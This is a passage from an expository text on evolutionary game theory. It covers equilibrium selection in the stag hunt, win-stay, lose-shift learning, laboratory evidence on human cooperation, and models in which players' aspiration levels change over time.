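Gradual improvement also fails. Suppose each player hunts stag with some probability and adjusts it in small steps, in whichever direction raises their own expected payoff. If each of the others hunts stag with probability p, stag pays 4pⁿ⁻¹ on average and hare pays 3. Hunting stag slightly more often is worthwhile only if

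pⁿ⁻¹ > 3/4.

With two players, p has to be above 0.75. With five, it has to be above 0.93, and below that everyone moves toward hare.

Small steps toward stag wouldn't help either, even if everyone took them together. If all n players hunt stag with probability p, choosing independently, each earns an average of 3 + p(4pⁿ⁻¹ − 3). This is less than 3 until p passes the same threshold. For five players, the average falls to about 1.5 when p is 0.62 and gets back to 3 only at 0.93, so they benefit only if they all switch to stag together and almost completely.

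### Rare mistakes and the safer equilibrium

With occasional mistakes, a population eventually leaves any equilibrium, so theorists ask where it spends most of its time. In many models the answer depends on risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two players and two moves, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its move is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to make either move. In the two-player hunt where hunting hare always yields 3, hunting stag yields an average of 2 against such an opponent. Hunting hare is therefore risk-dominant, although hunting stag is payoff-dominant.

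Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published one of the main models in 1993. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* describes it as a population in which every member plays every other in each period. The move with the higher average payoff then becomes more common, apart from rare mutations.

Among 100 players in the two-player hunt, hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only if at least 76 of them hunt stag. A population of hare hunters therefore needs 76 mutations at once to tip toward stag, while a population of stag hunters needs only 25 to tip toward hare. As mutations become rarer, the probability of 76 at once approaches zero relative to the probability of 25, so only hare hunting is stochastically stable.

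Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) reaches essentially the same conclusion for players who respond to a sample of past play. In games with more than two moves, however, the stochastically stable equilibrium can differ from the risk-dominant one.

These results describe the very long run. If 100 stag hunters all revise their choices every period and each has a 1% chance of erring, 25 of them would err at once about once every 10²⁷ periods. Over any realistic time, such a population stays at whichever equilibrium it started from. This stability depends on playing in pairs, because a single error is enough to end stag hunting in the five-player game.

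Players end up at the safer equilibrium because hare gives a good payoff even when they fail to coordinate. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, studies pure coordination games, where everyone gets zero unless they all make the same choice. In these games, players who usually choose a best reply, with some inertia and rare errors, reach an efficient equilibrium in the long run. If hare gave 3 only when both players hunted it and 0 otherwise, its average payoff against an opponent who chose by coin toss would be 1.5, compared with 2 for stag. The players could still get stuck on hare for a long time, but rare errors would eventually move them to stag.

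#### Players who like risk

A player's attitude to risk can also change which equilibrium lasts. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) models players who value an uncertain payoff Z at (1/β) log E[e^(βZ)], where E is the expected value. Players with a positive β like risk, and those with a negative β avoid it. At β = 1, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth about 3.3, more than a certain 3. Such players prefer stag once 36 percent of the population hunts it, while risk-neutral players need 75 percent. In this hunt, stag becomes the stochastically stable choice when β is above about 0.61.

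The change has to affect enough players. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which A pays 4 against A and 0 against B, while B pays 3 against A and 2 against B. The 30 percent of players who like risk choose A, and the cautious 70 percent choose B. Each player's choice is a strict best response by their own valuation, yet the average payoff is 1.97, less than the 2 they would get if everyone chose B and far below the 4 they would get if everyone chose A.

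A planner could make some of these players more willing to take risks. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that A becomes the long-run outcome if enough players change by a large enough amount. But changing too few players doesn't work, however bold they become, because the others still choose B.

### Why imitation can favor the better outcome

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, found an exception. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period, then adjust toward the move that actually earned more on average. As mutations become rare, the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

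Suppose 100 players are all hunting hare and two of them switch to stag by mistake. If those two are paired, they get 4 each while everyone else gets 3. Stag now has the higher average payoff, so everyone copies it. The reverse change takes at least 21 mistakes, and with exactly 21, every hare hunter has to be paired with a stag hunter to bring the average payoff from stag below 3.

If everyone copies the more successful move at once and the error rate is one percent, the escape from hare takes about 540 periods on average. Two isolated players using win-stay, lose-shift would take 10,000 rounds, because both have to make the mistake themselves. Imitators escape faster partly because they see other people's payoffs, so 98 players can learn from the success of two.

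Imitation doesn't help if everyone plays everyone else before copying. Two stag hunters in a population of 100 would each average only about 0.04, because each would meet the other once and hare hunters 98 times. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, trace the disagreement between the two models to the order in which theorists take two limits, making mutations rarer and adding more rounds between revisions.

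With ten rounds of random pairing per period, for example, two stag hunters would have to meet in at least eight rounds to earn more than hare hunters. The chance of this is about one in 200 trillion. That chance doesn't depend on the mutation rate, so if mutations become rare enough, this route is more likely than one that needs many mutations. But at any ordinary mutation rate it is too unlikely to matter, and the population behaves as it does in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model.

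Population size also affects which equilibrium prevails. Miękisz shows that the safer equilibrium can be stochastically stable in small populations. With four players in this hunt, a single hare hunter lowers the average payoff from hunting stag to 2.67, so everyone copies hare. In very large populations, the safer equilibrium also prevails at a fixed small mutation rate if players revise one at a time. When two stag hunters happen to meet, only one player switches to stag before random matching forms new pairs, and most stag hunters in the new pairs meet hare hunters.

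Robson and Vega-Redondo's result also relies on a stag hunt that two people can complete. If the hunt needs all five members of a group, two players who experiment can't produce a success for the others to copy.

### Why two Pavlov players can change together

Mutual defection is also a strict equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma, and best-response players never leave it. Two Pavlov players do leave it, because each changes its move after a low payoff. Neither knows that the other is about to change, but if each makes an error one percent of the time, there is a 98 percent chance that both switch to cooperation in the next round.

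If all five hunters were disappointed with hare, they would switch to stag together with a probability of about 95 percent. But a hunter who is satisfied with a payoff of 3 switches only by mistake, so each satisfied hunter adds another mistake that has to happen in the same round as the other switches.

Players who are all disappointed will all change moves, but their disappointment doesn't determine which move they choose next. Two Pavlov players switch from mutual defection to cooperation because it is the only other move. If there were three moves and each disappointed player picked one of the other two at random, five players would all pick the best one only once in 32 attempts on average.

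The players also have to start from the same move, because if their moves differ and they all switch, their moves will still differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, players with different moves end up on the same move because the temptation payoff keeps the defector on D while the exploited cooperator shifts to D.

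## Do people follow the rule, and do they stay in poor outcomes?

The calculations so far assume players who follow the rule exactly, apart from rare slips, but people in laboratory games follow it much less closely. When they can see only their own payoffs, they tend to repeat a choice that paid well, but after a poor payoff they are about as likely to repeat their choice as to change it. Researchers disagree about whether people use Pavlov at all in the prisoner's dilemma, where players also see each other's moves.

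### The prisoner's dilemma

An early study, Wedekind and Milinski's *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), produced the result most favorable to Pavlov. They classified 70 percent of their players as Pavlovian and 30 percent as similar to generous tit-for-tat, and the proportions were the same whether the players moved simultaneously or took turns. According to the website Frozen Evolution, the players were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern, who played for money and didn't know the theory of the game.

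The Pavlovian players did better in the simultaneous game and the generous ones in the alternating game, as the theory predicts. But the Pavlovian players didn't follow Pavlov strictly. They lost less to defectors than strict Pavlov players would, and were quicker to exploit cooperators.

Milinski and Wedekind's *Working Memory Constrains Human Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1998) suggests that the Pavlovian players used more memory than strict Pavlov requires. Some participants had to search for matching pairs of cards between rounds, and under this load fewer of them played like Pavlov and more played like tit-for-tat. Strict Pavlov needs very little memory, about as much as tit-for-tat, so the card game should not have caused this shift if the players had only been reacting to their last payoff.

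*The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) found that participants used their strategies less well when a second task made them keep updating what they held in memory. Tasks that only made them hold on to the same information did not have this effect.

The figure of 70 percent also depends on what counts as Pavlovian. *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007) used Wedekind and Milinski's test of how often a player cooperates after defecting on a cooperator (DC). Tit-for-tat players always cooperate then, and Pavlov players never do. The paper classed players as Pavlovian if they cooperated at most a third of the time after DC, and as tit-for-tat-like if they did so at least two thirds of the time. But players who always defect, or who follow Grim, never cooperate after DC either. Pavlov players differ from both in what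 they do after mutual defection, which the test doesn't measure.

In the prisoner's dilemma part of this experiment, 48 students played twelve rounds in pairs without knowing when the game would end. The benefit of cooperation was four times its cost, which suits Pavlov well. The test classified 15 students as Pavlovian and 7 as tit-for-tat-like, and left 26 undefined. Overall, the students cooperated on only 29 percent of moves. After mutual defection, strict Pavlov players cooperate and strict tit-for-tat players defect, but Kümmerli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two labelled groups, even after adding the students who had played a second game.

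Labeling players from a few rounds can also make identical players look like different types. Yves Breitmoser's *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity* (2015) describes most players by a single pattern: they cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random after anything else. Suppose 48 identical players each face DC twice, with a 40 percent chance of cooperating each time. By chance, about 17 of them will defect both times and count as Pavlovian, 8 will cooperate both times and count as tit-for-tat-like, and 23 will do one of each. The experiment's counts were close to this, at 15, 7 and 26. The students may still have differed, but the labels are weak evidence that they did.

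Later studies mostly compare whole strategies. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, review experiments in which another round is always possible. They conclude that the dominant strategies are tit-for-tat and its variants, always defect, and Grim, and that Pavlov has little support.

In some of the studies they review, including one by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2019), participants choose a strategy in advance, and it then determines their moves. Other researchers calculate which strategy on a list best explains each participant's moves, so a strategy missing from the list can't turn up in the results. Others estimate how often participants cooperate after each outcome. If two players cooperate in every round, their moves fit always cooperate, tit-for-tat, Grim and Pavlov equally well.

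Mistakes make these strategies easier to tell apart, and Pavlov should be most useful when mistakes occur. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) therefore ran games in which the computer sometimes reversed a participant's move. Participants knew how often this happened, but not whether a particular defection by their partner was intentional. Rossetti and Hilbe report that participants tended to excuse a first defection and retaliate only after several, which requires a longer memory than Pavlov uses.

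Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people may find Pavlov counterintuitive because its players recover from a mistake only after both have defected. By then, the player who made the mistake has defected twice in a row, and a human partner might not see this as a step toward cooperation.

Pavlov still appears in some of the newer evidence. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (2022) grouped players by their behavior, without a preset list of strategies. Among players who kept the same partner, it found some who resembled Pavlov, along with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and players who resembled tit-for-tat. The study also suggests that in games of fewer than about 25 rounds, people are mostly still learning how to play, which would apply to the twelve-round game above.

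### Cooperating without knowing it

Mutual Fate Control, a game in which each player's payoff depends only on the other's choice, is a more direct test of win-stay, lose-shift. In the *minimal social situation*, people play this game repeatedly without seeing the payoff table or each other's choices. In the strict version, they don't know that another player exists, so they can't form expectations about a partner and have little information except their own choices and payoffs.

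Two players who strictly followed win-stay, lose-shift would cooperate by the third round, but people take much longer. In the first experiments, by Joseph Sidowski and colleagues in the 1950s, players received points when the other cooperated and electric shocks when the other defected. Colman and colleagues report that in the early experiments, cooperative choices typically reached about 75 percent after 200 rounds, and only a few pairs settled on cooperating every time. *Learning under minimal information* (Mitropoulos, 2000) gives the same percentage for 100 rounds.

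Some early evidence favored the rule. Harold Kelley and colleagues found in 1962 that cooperation developed when players chose simultaneously but not when they took turns, as win-stay, lose-shift predicts. However, they found clear support only for the "win-stay" half. Players often repeated a choice that had brought a reward but didn't reliably change one that hadn't.

Mitropoulos repeated the simultaneous game with 17 pairs for 100 rounds, paying 0.30 German marks for each reward. Participants knew that they had a partner but not how the payoffs worked. The average share of cooperative choices rose from about 54 to 66 percent, which looks like slow learning even though hardly any pair learned slowly. Seven pairs ended up cooperating, five of them by round nine, and most players in the other ten pairs cooperated about half the time throughout.

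In the ten unsuccessful pairs, players changed their choice after 37 percent of rewards and 42 percent of failures, so the payoff made little difference to whether they switched. These figures leave out the seven successful pairs, whose behavior fits the rule much better, but all 17 pairs should have reached cooperation if they had strictly followed win-stay, lose-shift.

In eight pairs, both players defected in round one. Under the rule, all sixteen players should then have switched to cooperation, but only ten did. In three of these pairs both players switched, and they went on cooperating for almost the whole game. Another pair cooperated in the first two rounds, so both players were rewarded twice in a row. One of them still switched in round three, and the pair never settled on cooperation.

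Many participants seem to have been testing theories about the game. Some made the same choice for long stretches, and others alternated for a while regardless of the result. One player defected in almost every round and later said that the other player must have misunderstood the situation. The player who defected apparently believed that both were supposed to make the same choice every time. Mitropoulos concludes that the participants' behavior was more complicated than the game required, and that it cost them money.

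### Why some groups should succeed and others fail

The minimal social situation can also involve more than two players, arranged in a ring so that each player's choice determines the next player's payoff. A player gets a reward if the previous player cooperates and a poor payoff if the previous player defects.

Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved in 1990 that win-stay, lose-shift always leads to full cooperation if the number of players is a power of two, such as 2, 4, 8 or 16. To see why, write 0 for C and 1 for D, and let xᵢ be player i's current choice. The player keeps this choice if the previous player chose 0 and changes it if the previous player chose 1. The next choice is therefore

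xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

Applying the rule again gives xᵢ + 2xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₋₂. The middle term is always 0, so after two rounds the choice is xᵢ + xᵢ₋₂. After four rounds it is xᵢ + xᵢ₋₄, and after eight it is xᵢ + xᵢ₋₈. In a ring of four, counting back four places returns to the same player, so the choice after four rounds is xᵢ + xᵢ = 0 and everyone cooperates. The same happens after eight rounds in a ring of eight.

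An odd-sized group reaches full cooperation only if everyone happens to make the same first choice. Everyone cooperates in the next round only if all players make the same choice in this one, whether C or D. Everyone defects in the next round only if C and D alternate around the ring in this one, which is impossible with an odd number of players. If players make their first choice by coin toss, the chance that they all match is 1 in 4 for three players and 1 in 16 for five. In a ring of six, where C and D can alternate, 4 of the 64 possible starting combinations lead to cooperation.

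Colman and colleagues tested these predictions with 85 students in ten pairs, five groups of three, five groups of four and five groups of six. The students made 200 choices and received 5 pence each time the previous player cooperated. None of them guessed that other people affected their payoffs.

| Players in the ring | What strict win-stay, lose-shift predicts | Cooperative choices, rounds 1–50 | Cooperative choices, rounds 151–200 |
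|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full cooperation by round 3 | 57% | 67% |
| 3 | Full cooperation in 1 group in 4 | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | Full cooperation by round 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | Full cooperation in 1 group in 16 | 55% | 56% |

Only the pairs improved. Their improvement narrowly missed statistical significance in a standard comparison of the four blocks of 50 rounds, but a more sensitive analysis of all 200 rounds found a clear upward trend. The main problem for the theory is that the groups of four did not improve, since it predicts that they should have succeeded almost as quickly as the pairs.

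The students broke the rule far too often for it to work in a larger group. In pairs, they changed a rewarded choice 29 percent of the time at first and 16 percent by the end. After an unrewarded choice, students in groups of every size repeated it about half the time instead of switching.

Suppose that people break the rule after 20 percent of rewards and 50 percent of failures, and that one player defects while everyone else cooperates. A pair then has about a 10 percent chance of returning to full cooperation without another error, while a group of four, which needs four correct rounds instead of two, has about a 0.04 percent chance.

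Colman and colleagues simulated players who started with these error rates and made fewer errors over time. Simulated pairs cooperated 54 percent of the time in the first 50 rounds and 67 percent in the last 50, close to the students' 57 and 67 percent. The simulated groups of four stayed at about 50 percent. But the researchers had picked the error rates to match the data, and some more complicated learning models can produce the same pattern. The researchers prefer noisy win-stay, lose-shift because it is simpler. The results therefore fit a loose version of the rule but don't show that people use it.

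Errors would do less damage if they only made players cooperate more. Under a rule called Optimistic Pavlov, players always cooperate when win-stay, lose-shift requires it, and sometimes when it requires them to defect. Colman proved in 2005 that this rule makes cooperation practically certain in the long run, whatever the size of the group. The participants couldn't have followed it deliberately, because they didn't know which button meant cooperation.

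In further experiments, telling participants that their computers were linked made no noticeable difference. Neither did raising the stakes for groups of three and four to a gain of £1 or a loss of 50 pence per round. Letting participants talk during breaks helped pairs and two of the five groups of three, but not groups of four.

### People in coordination games

In the minimal social situation, every outcome except full cooperation disappoints at least one player. People stay in these outcomes because they don't follow the rule closely enough. Coordination games involve the opposite problem, where nobody has a reason to leave a poor outcome.

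John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1991) reported an example in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*. In one of their games, nine players each picked a number from 1 to 7, ten times in a row. Each player's payoff rose with the group's median choice and fell with the distance between their own choice and the median. Each player earned $1.30 if all nine picked 7, and $1.00 if all nine picked 4.

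In every group that played this game, the median was 4 or 5 in the first round and was unchanged in the tenth. No player could earn more by changing only their own number. With the median at 4, a player who picked 7 would earn only 55 cents. The median would rise only if at least five of the nine players chose higher numbers in the same round.

But players don't always stay where they start. In 1990, the same researchers studied a game in which payoffs depended on the lowest number anyone chose. Large groups soon fell to the worst equilibrium, while most pairs who kept playing together reached the best one. Satisfaction alone can't explain the large groups' result, since many players began with higher choices and then lowered them.

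In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled eight stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. Participants changed partners during the game and couldn't communicate before choosing. Three of the experiments included a game equivalent to the earlier stag hunt in which hare always pays 3. In this game, 60 percent of participants hunted stag in the first round and 56 percent in the eighth.

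Sessions differed widely around these averages. By round eight, the share of people hunting stag ranged from zero in at least one session to 100 percent in another. A small change in the payoffs also mattered a good deal. When hare always paid 4 and hunting stag together paid 5, the share hunting stag fell from 41 percent in the first round to 13 percent in the eighth. So people move toward the worse equilibrium, as well as staying in it, when the better one is available.

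Dal Bó and colleagues explain much of the variation by the size of stag's "basin of attraction", the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which hunting stag is still the better choice. It is 25 percent in the first of these two games and 20 percent in the second. Across all the experiments, participants hunted stag more often when the basin was larger, and this relation strengthened with experience.

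Risk dominance, which means that stag has a basin larger than 50 percent, predicts less reliably whether people hunt stag. In the two games where stag was risk-dominant, 96 and 100 percent of participants hunted it by round eight. In the other games, the share ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Part of this variation may come from how often the same two people met. Among games with a basin of 20 percent, participants hunted stag more in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more often.

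### Satisfaction, beliefs or caution?

A person who keeps hunting hare may be satisfied with the payoff, as a follower of win-stay, lose-shift would be. But they may also expect others to hunt hare, or prefer a safe payoff to a risky one. In the nine-player experiment, all three explanations predict that the group will stay where it is.

*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck, 2001) helps to separate them. It compared three games in which hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 80 percent likely to do the same. The games differed in how much a player loses by making the worse choice. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each round.

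The table gives the payoffs together with the shares from the pooled data. The last row also includes participants in a later experiment with an equivalent game.

| Cost of the worse choice | Both hunt stag | Stag alone | Hare alone | Both hunt hare | Hunted stag in round 1 | Hunted stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 53% | 31% |
| Medium | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 70% | 55% |
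| Low | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 75% | 71% |

Suppose everyone in these games follows strict win-stay, lose-shift with an aspiration level of 12. Only a payoff of 0 then counts as a loss, so players hunt stag only if they and their last partner both did. If a share s of a large population hunts stag in one round, s² will hunt it in the next. Starting at 70 percent, the share falls to 49, 24 and 6 percent, and is close to zero by the fifth round. The next table gives the predicted shares up to round eight for several aspiration levels, starting from the observed first-round shares.

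| Hunting stag in round 8 | High cost | Medium cost | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 31% | 55% | 71% |
| Aspiration level 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aspiration level 35 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Aspiration level 40 | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Aspiration level 45 | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% |

No single aspiration level reproduces the results. A level of 35 comes closest, because it at least predicts less stag hunting in the first game than in the other two. A population with mixed aspiration levels and frequent errors might come closer. But the rule can't explain why a quarter to nearly half of the participants chose hare in the first round, before they had received any payoff.

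A simple theory based on beliefs doesn't fit perfectly either. Players who always choose the better move, given what they expect from their partner, should behave the same way in all three games, because the threshold is 80 percent in each. The differences make more sense if people compare expected payoffs imprecisely and make fewer errors when errors reduce their payoff more. This would also explain why participants in the pooled experiments responded to the size of stag's basin.

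Ordinary caution about money seems to matter less. Some of the pooled experiments paid participants in lottery tickets, which should in theory remove the effect of their attitudes to risk. Dal Bó and colleagues found that this made no consistent difference to how often participants hunted stag, and their new experiment gave the same result. People therefore seem to react more to uncertainty about what their partner will do than to risk in general.

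These experiments still can't show why a particular person keeps choosing hare. Researchers could find out by replacing the partner with a computer and telling the participant how it will play. Rossetti and Hilbe note that experimenters already use computerized opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose someone has been hunting hare for a guaranteed payoff of 3, and hunting stag together gives each player 4. The three explanations predict different responses to two announcements.

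| Reason for hunting hare | "The computer will hunt stag" | "The computer will hunt stag with a probability of 90 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with 3 | Hare | Hare |
| Expected the partner to hunt hare | Stag | Stag |
| Dislikes risk | Stag | Stag or hare, depending on how strong the dislike is |

With the second announcement, hunting stag has an average payoff of 3.6, so a participant who switches to stag only after the first announcement is probably avoiding risk. A participant who understands the payoffs and keeps hunting hare after both announcements is behaving as win-stay, lose-shift predicts.

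## Can changing aspirations lead players to the better outcome?

Players who sometimes repeat a losing move end up hunting stag together if they aspire to a payoff of 4, but rarely do if they aspire to 2. The right aspiration level depends on the payoffs, which players using win-stay, lose-shift may not know. One remedy is to let the level change with experience, so that players who do well come to aspire to more.

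Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the stag hunt in which a player gets 4 points for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare together, 2 for hunting hare alone and 0 for hunting stag alone. A dissatisfied player shifts with a probability of 10 percent for each point by which the payoff falls short of their aspiration.

### Why averaging is not enough

Suppose each player's aspiration level is a running average of past payoffs that moves a tenth of the way toward the latest payoff after every round. If two players start out aspiring to 2 and both hunt hare, they get 3 each. Their aspirations rise toward 3 but never pass it, so hare always counts as a win.

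Players who start out aspiring to 4 do a little better. Hare gives them a full point less than they aspire to in the first round, 0.9 less in the second, and 0.81 less in the third. Their chance of trying stag shrinks at the same rate, from 10 percent to 9 and then 8.1. The chance that neither of them ever tries it is 13 percent, and anyone who tries it alone gets 0, which lowers that player's aspiration further.

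Chasparis and colleagues prove that players who learn in this way eventually repeat the same moves forever, and that any combination of moves can last. For example, someone who hunts stag alone for long enough comes to expect a payoff of 0 and is then satisfied with it. Averaging therefore makes aspirations realistic only about the payoffs from the moves players are already making.

### Aspirations that match what players earn

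Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, asked which aspirations could last. Their players choose moves at random, with a probability for each. If a move's payoff is above the player's aspiration level, that move becomes more likely, and if it is below, the player gives every other move some chance in the next round. A payoff exactly at the aspiration level leaves the probabilities unchanged. Occasionally a player "trembles", meaning that they start again from randomly chosen probabilities.

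In this model, aspirations stay fixed during play, but they must equal the average payoffs they produce when trembles are very rare. Without trembles, this requirement would exclude almost nothing, because players who expect exactly what they are getting have no reason to change.

With trembles, an aspiration level of 3 fails the test in the stag hunt above. Players who expect 3 can move between hare and stag after a single mistake, so they spend part of their time on each and average more than 3. Only an aspiration level of 4 is consistent with the payoffs it leads to.

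The conclusion changes if hunting hare alone pays more than hunting it together. With the two payoffs swapped, hare pays 3 alone and 2 together. If Ann and Ben expect 2 and Ann tries stag, she gets 0 and Ben gets 3, so he stays with hare and she goes back to it. Reaching stag takes two trembles, but leaving it takes only one, because a player who tries hare alone gets 3 and is satisfied. As trembles become rare, the players hunt hare almost all the time and earn the 2 they expected. An aspiration level of 4 is also consistent in this game, so the outcome depends on where aspirations begin.

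A large reward for coordinating does not remove the worse outcome. If hunting stag together paid 10 in the second game, stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet players who aspired to 2 could still keep earning 2 and have no reason to change. In Young's model and that of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, by contrast, rare mistakes would select stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bendor and colleagues find that both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can last.

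These results identify which aspirations can be stable, but not how players reach them. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) adds a process in which players keep their aspirations fixed for a long series of games, then revise them in light of their average payoff before the next series. A pair of moves can then last if it is efficient and gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves. It can also last if it is a strict "protected" Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates does worse and does not hurt the other. Hunting hare together is protected in the second game but not in the first. A range of starting aspirations leads to each lasting outcome, so players who start with low aspirations can still end up with a poor result.

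### How a small jolt upsets a poor outcome

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, let aspirations change during play and disturbed the aspirations themselves. After each round,

new aspiration = old aspiration + η(payoff − old aspiration) + jolt.

The number η is the updating speed. The jolt is usually zero, but with a small probability it is a random amount up or down. A player shifts only after a disappointing payoff, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. If η is small enough and jolts are rare enough, two players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate most of the time in the long run. Debraj Ray, one of the four authors, extends this conclusion to coordination and common-interest games in a summary.

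In the stag hunt, suppose Ann and Ben both hunt hare and expect 3, and a jolt raises Ann's aspiration to 3.05.

1. Hare now disappoints Ann slightly. She has a chance of about half a percent per round of trying stag, until her aspiration drifts back to 3.
2. If she tries it, she gets 0 and Ben gets 2. Both are now well short of what they expect.
3. Ben shifts to stag with a probability of 10 percent, and Ann stays on it with a probability of about 70 percent. They may miss each other for several rounds, but they end up together on stag about one time in five, and otherwise return to hare.
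4. On stag, both get 4, which is more than either expects. They stay, and their aspirations climb toward 4.

Slow updating matters because it keeps Ann slightly disappointed for longer. The table gives the chance that she tries stag at least once before her aspiration settles back to 3.

| Updating speed η | Chance that Ann tries stag |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.001 | 99% |

An upward jolt can also disturb two players who hunt stag and expect 4. If Ann's aspiration rises to 4.05, she may try hare, which pays her 2 and leaves Ben with 0. Both players still expect about 4, and only hunting stag together pays that much, so even hunting hare together disappoints them and they keep searching. At these aspiration levels they need about 20 rounds on average to find stag again. If η is 0.001, their aspirations fall by only a few hundredths in that time. If η is 0.1, their aspirations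 may well fall far enough for hare to satisfy them before they return to stag.

A downward jolt has no effect at either outcome, because a player who expects less is still satisfied. The time spent at each outcome therefore depends on how often an upward jolt moves the players in each direction. If it moved them from hare to stag one time in five and from stag to hare one time in a thousand, they would spend about 99.5 percent of the time on stag. As updating slows, the probability of moving from stag to hare shrinks toward zero, but the probability of moving from hare to stag does not.

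Mutual defection breaks down by a different route, because a lone cooperator makes the other player better off. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players defect and expect 1. If a jolt leads Ann to try cooperating, Ben gets 5 for as long as she continues, and his aspiration rises. When Ann goes back to defecting, Ben gets 1 again, which no longer satisfies him, so he may try cooperating himself. Mutual defection can therefore last in the 1994 model, where aspirations stay fixed during play, but it gives way when aspirations move.

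Neither route works in the stag hunt where hare always gives 3. Ben gets 3 from hare whether or not Ann tries stag, so her switch neither disappoints him nor raises his aspiration. He will join her only if a jolt of his own leads him to try stag while she is still hunting it.

### More than two players

Chasparis and colleagues extended this kind of learning to any number of players and moves. They also found that the proof by Karandikar and colleagues relied on a mathematical property the process does not have, and they replaced that part of the proof.

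Their definition of a coordination game is broader than the usual one. It requires a set of desirable outcomes with three properties:

- Every player does at least as well in a desirable outcome as in any other. In a *strict* coordination game, every player does better.
- From any outcome that is neither desirable nor a Nash equilibrium, some player can gain by changing alone without making anyone else worse off.
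- From any equilibrium outside the desirable set, players can change moves one after another in such a way that, at each step, everyone who has moved and the next player in line earn less than they did at the equilibrium.

The third property allows dissatisfaction to spread. One player's experiment disappoints a second player, whose change disappoints a third, until everyone is searching. The stag hunt at the start of this section has this property, but the version in which hare always pays 3 does not.

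The main theorem applies to strict coordination games. As updating becomes slower, the share of time spent outside the desirable outcomes approaches zero, provided that jolts are small and very rare and the payoffs meet one of two conditions. Either each player gets their highest payoff in every desirable outcome, or the payoff differences between players within any outcome are smaller than the payoff gap between desirable and undesirable outcomes. The stag hunt meets the first condition. The proof covers jolts of up to one sixteenth of a point in this game, which is why the example above used 0.05.

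But a jolt is much less likely to succeed in a larger group. Suppose five players all have to hunt stag to get 4 each. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if everyone hunts hare and 2 otherwise, and a player who hunts stag gets 0 unless everyone hunts stag. This game satisfies the definition, so the theorem applies. If all five expect 3 and one of them tries stag, the others are disappointed and may follow, but they reach stag together before everyone is back on hare only about 0.7 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for two players. Bendor and colleagues likewise observe that the coordination needed to restore cooperation grows exponentially harder with the number of players. They conclude that with infinitely many players, each of whom has no noticeable effect on the rest, only Nash equilibria can last.

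Chasparis and colleagues also simulated a network of six players, each of whom could set up links with two neighbours. Players earned 1 for every other player connected to them by a path and lost a little for each link they set up. The best outcome was a ring in which everyone had one link and earned 4.875. In a typical run, the players eventually spent nearly all their time in the ring, and their aspirations converged on its payoff. This was not a strict coordination game, so the result suggests that the theorem holds more widely than they had proved.

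### Starting with high aspirations

If aspirations tend to sink to the level of a poor outcome, players might do better by starting with high ones. Pazgal (1998), in *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, studied games in which one outcome is best for everyone. He found that if initial aspirations are high enough, and under certain assumptions about trembles, players converge to this outcome with probability close to one. Simulations suggested that the exact form of the trembles mattered little. According to Chasparis and colleagues, Youngse Kim reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for symmetric coordination games with two players and two moves.

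In the stag hunt, aspirations have to start above the worse outcome's payoff and stay there long enough for the players to find the better one. Two players whose aspirations stayed at 3.5 would take about 48 rounds on average to get from hare to stag, earning about 2.6 per round on the way. If η is 0.1, their aspirations fall to about 3 within eight rounds, and the search is likely to end on hare. If η is 0.001, their aspirations hardly move in 48 rounds, giving them time to search.

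Some models keep aspirations fixed and let players learn gradually which move to make. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated one by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache from 2002. After each round, a player calculates a stimulus s, which is the payoff minus the aspiration level, divided by the largest such difference the game allows. If p is the probability of the move just made and l is the learning rate, then

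p increases by l·s·(1 − p) after a good result and decreases by l·|s|·p after a bad one.

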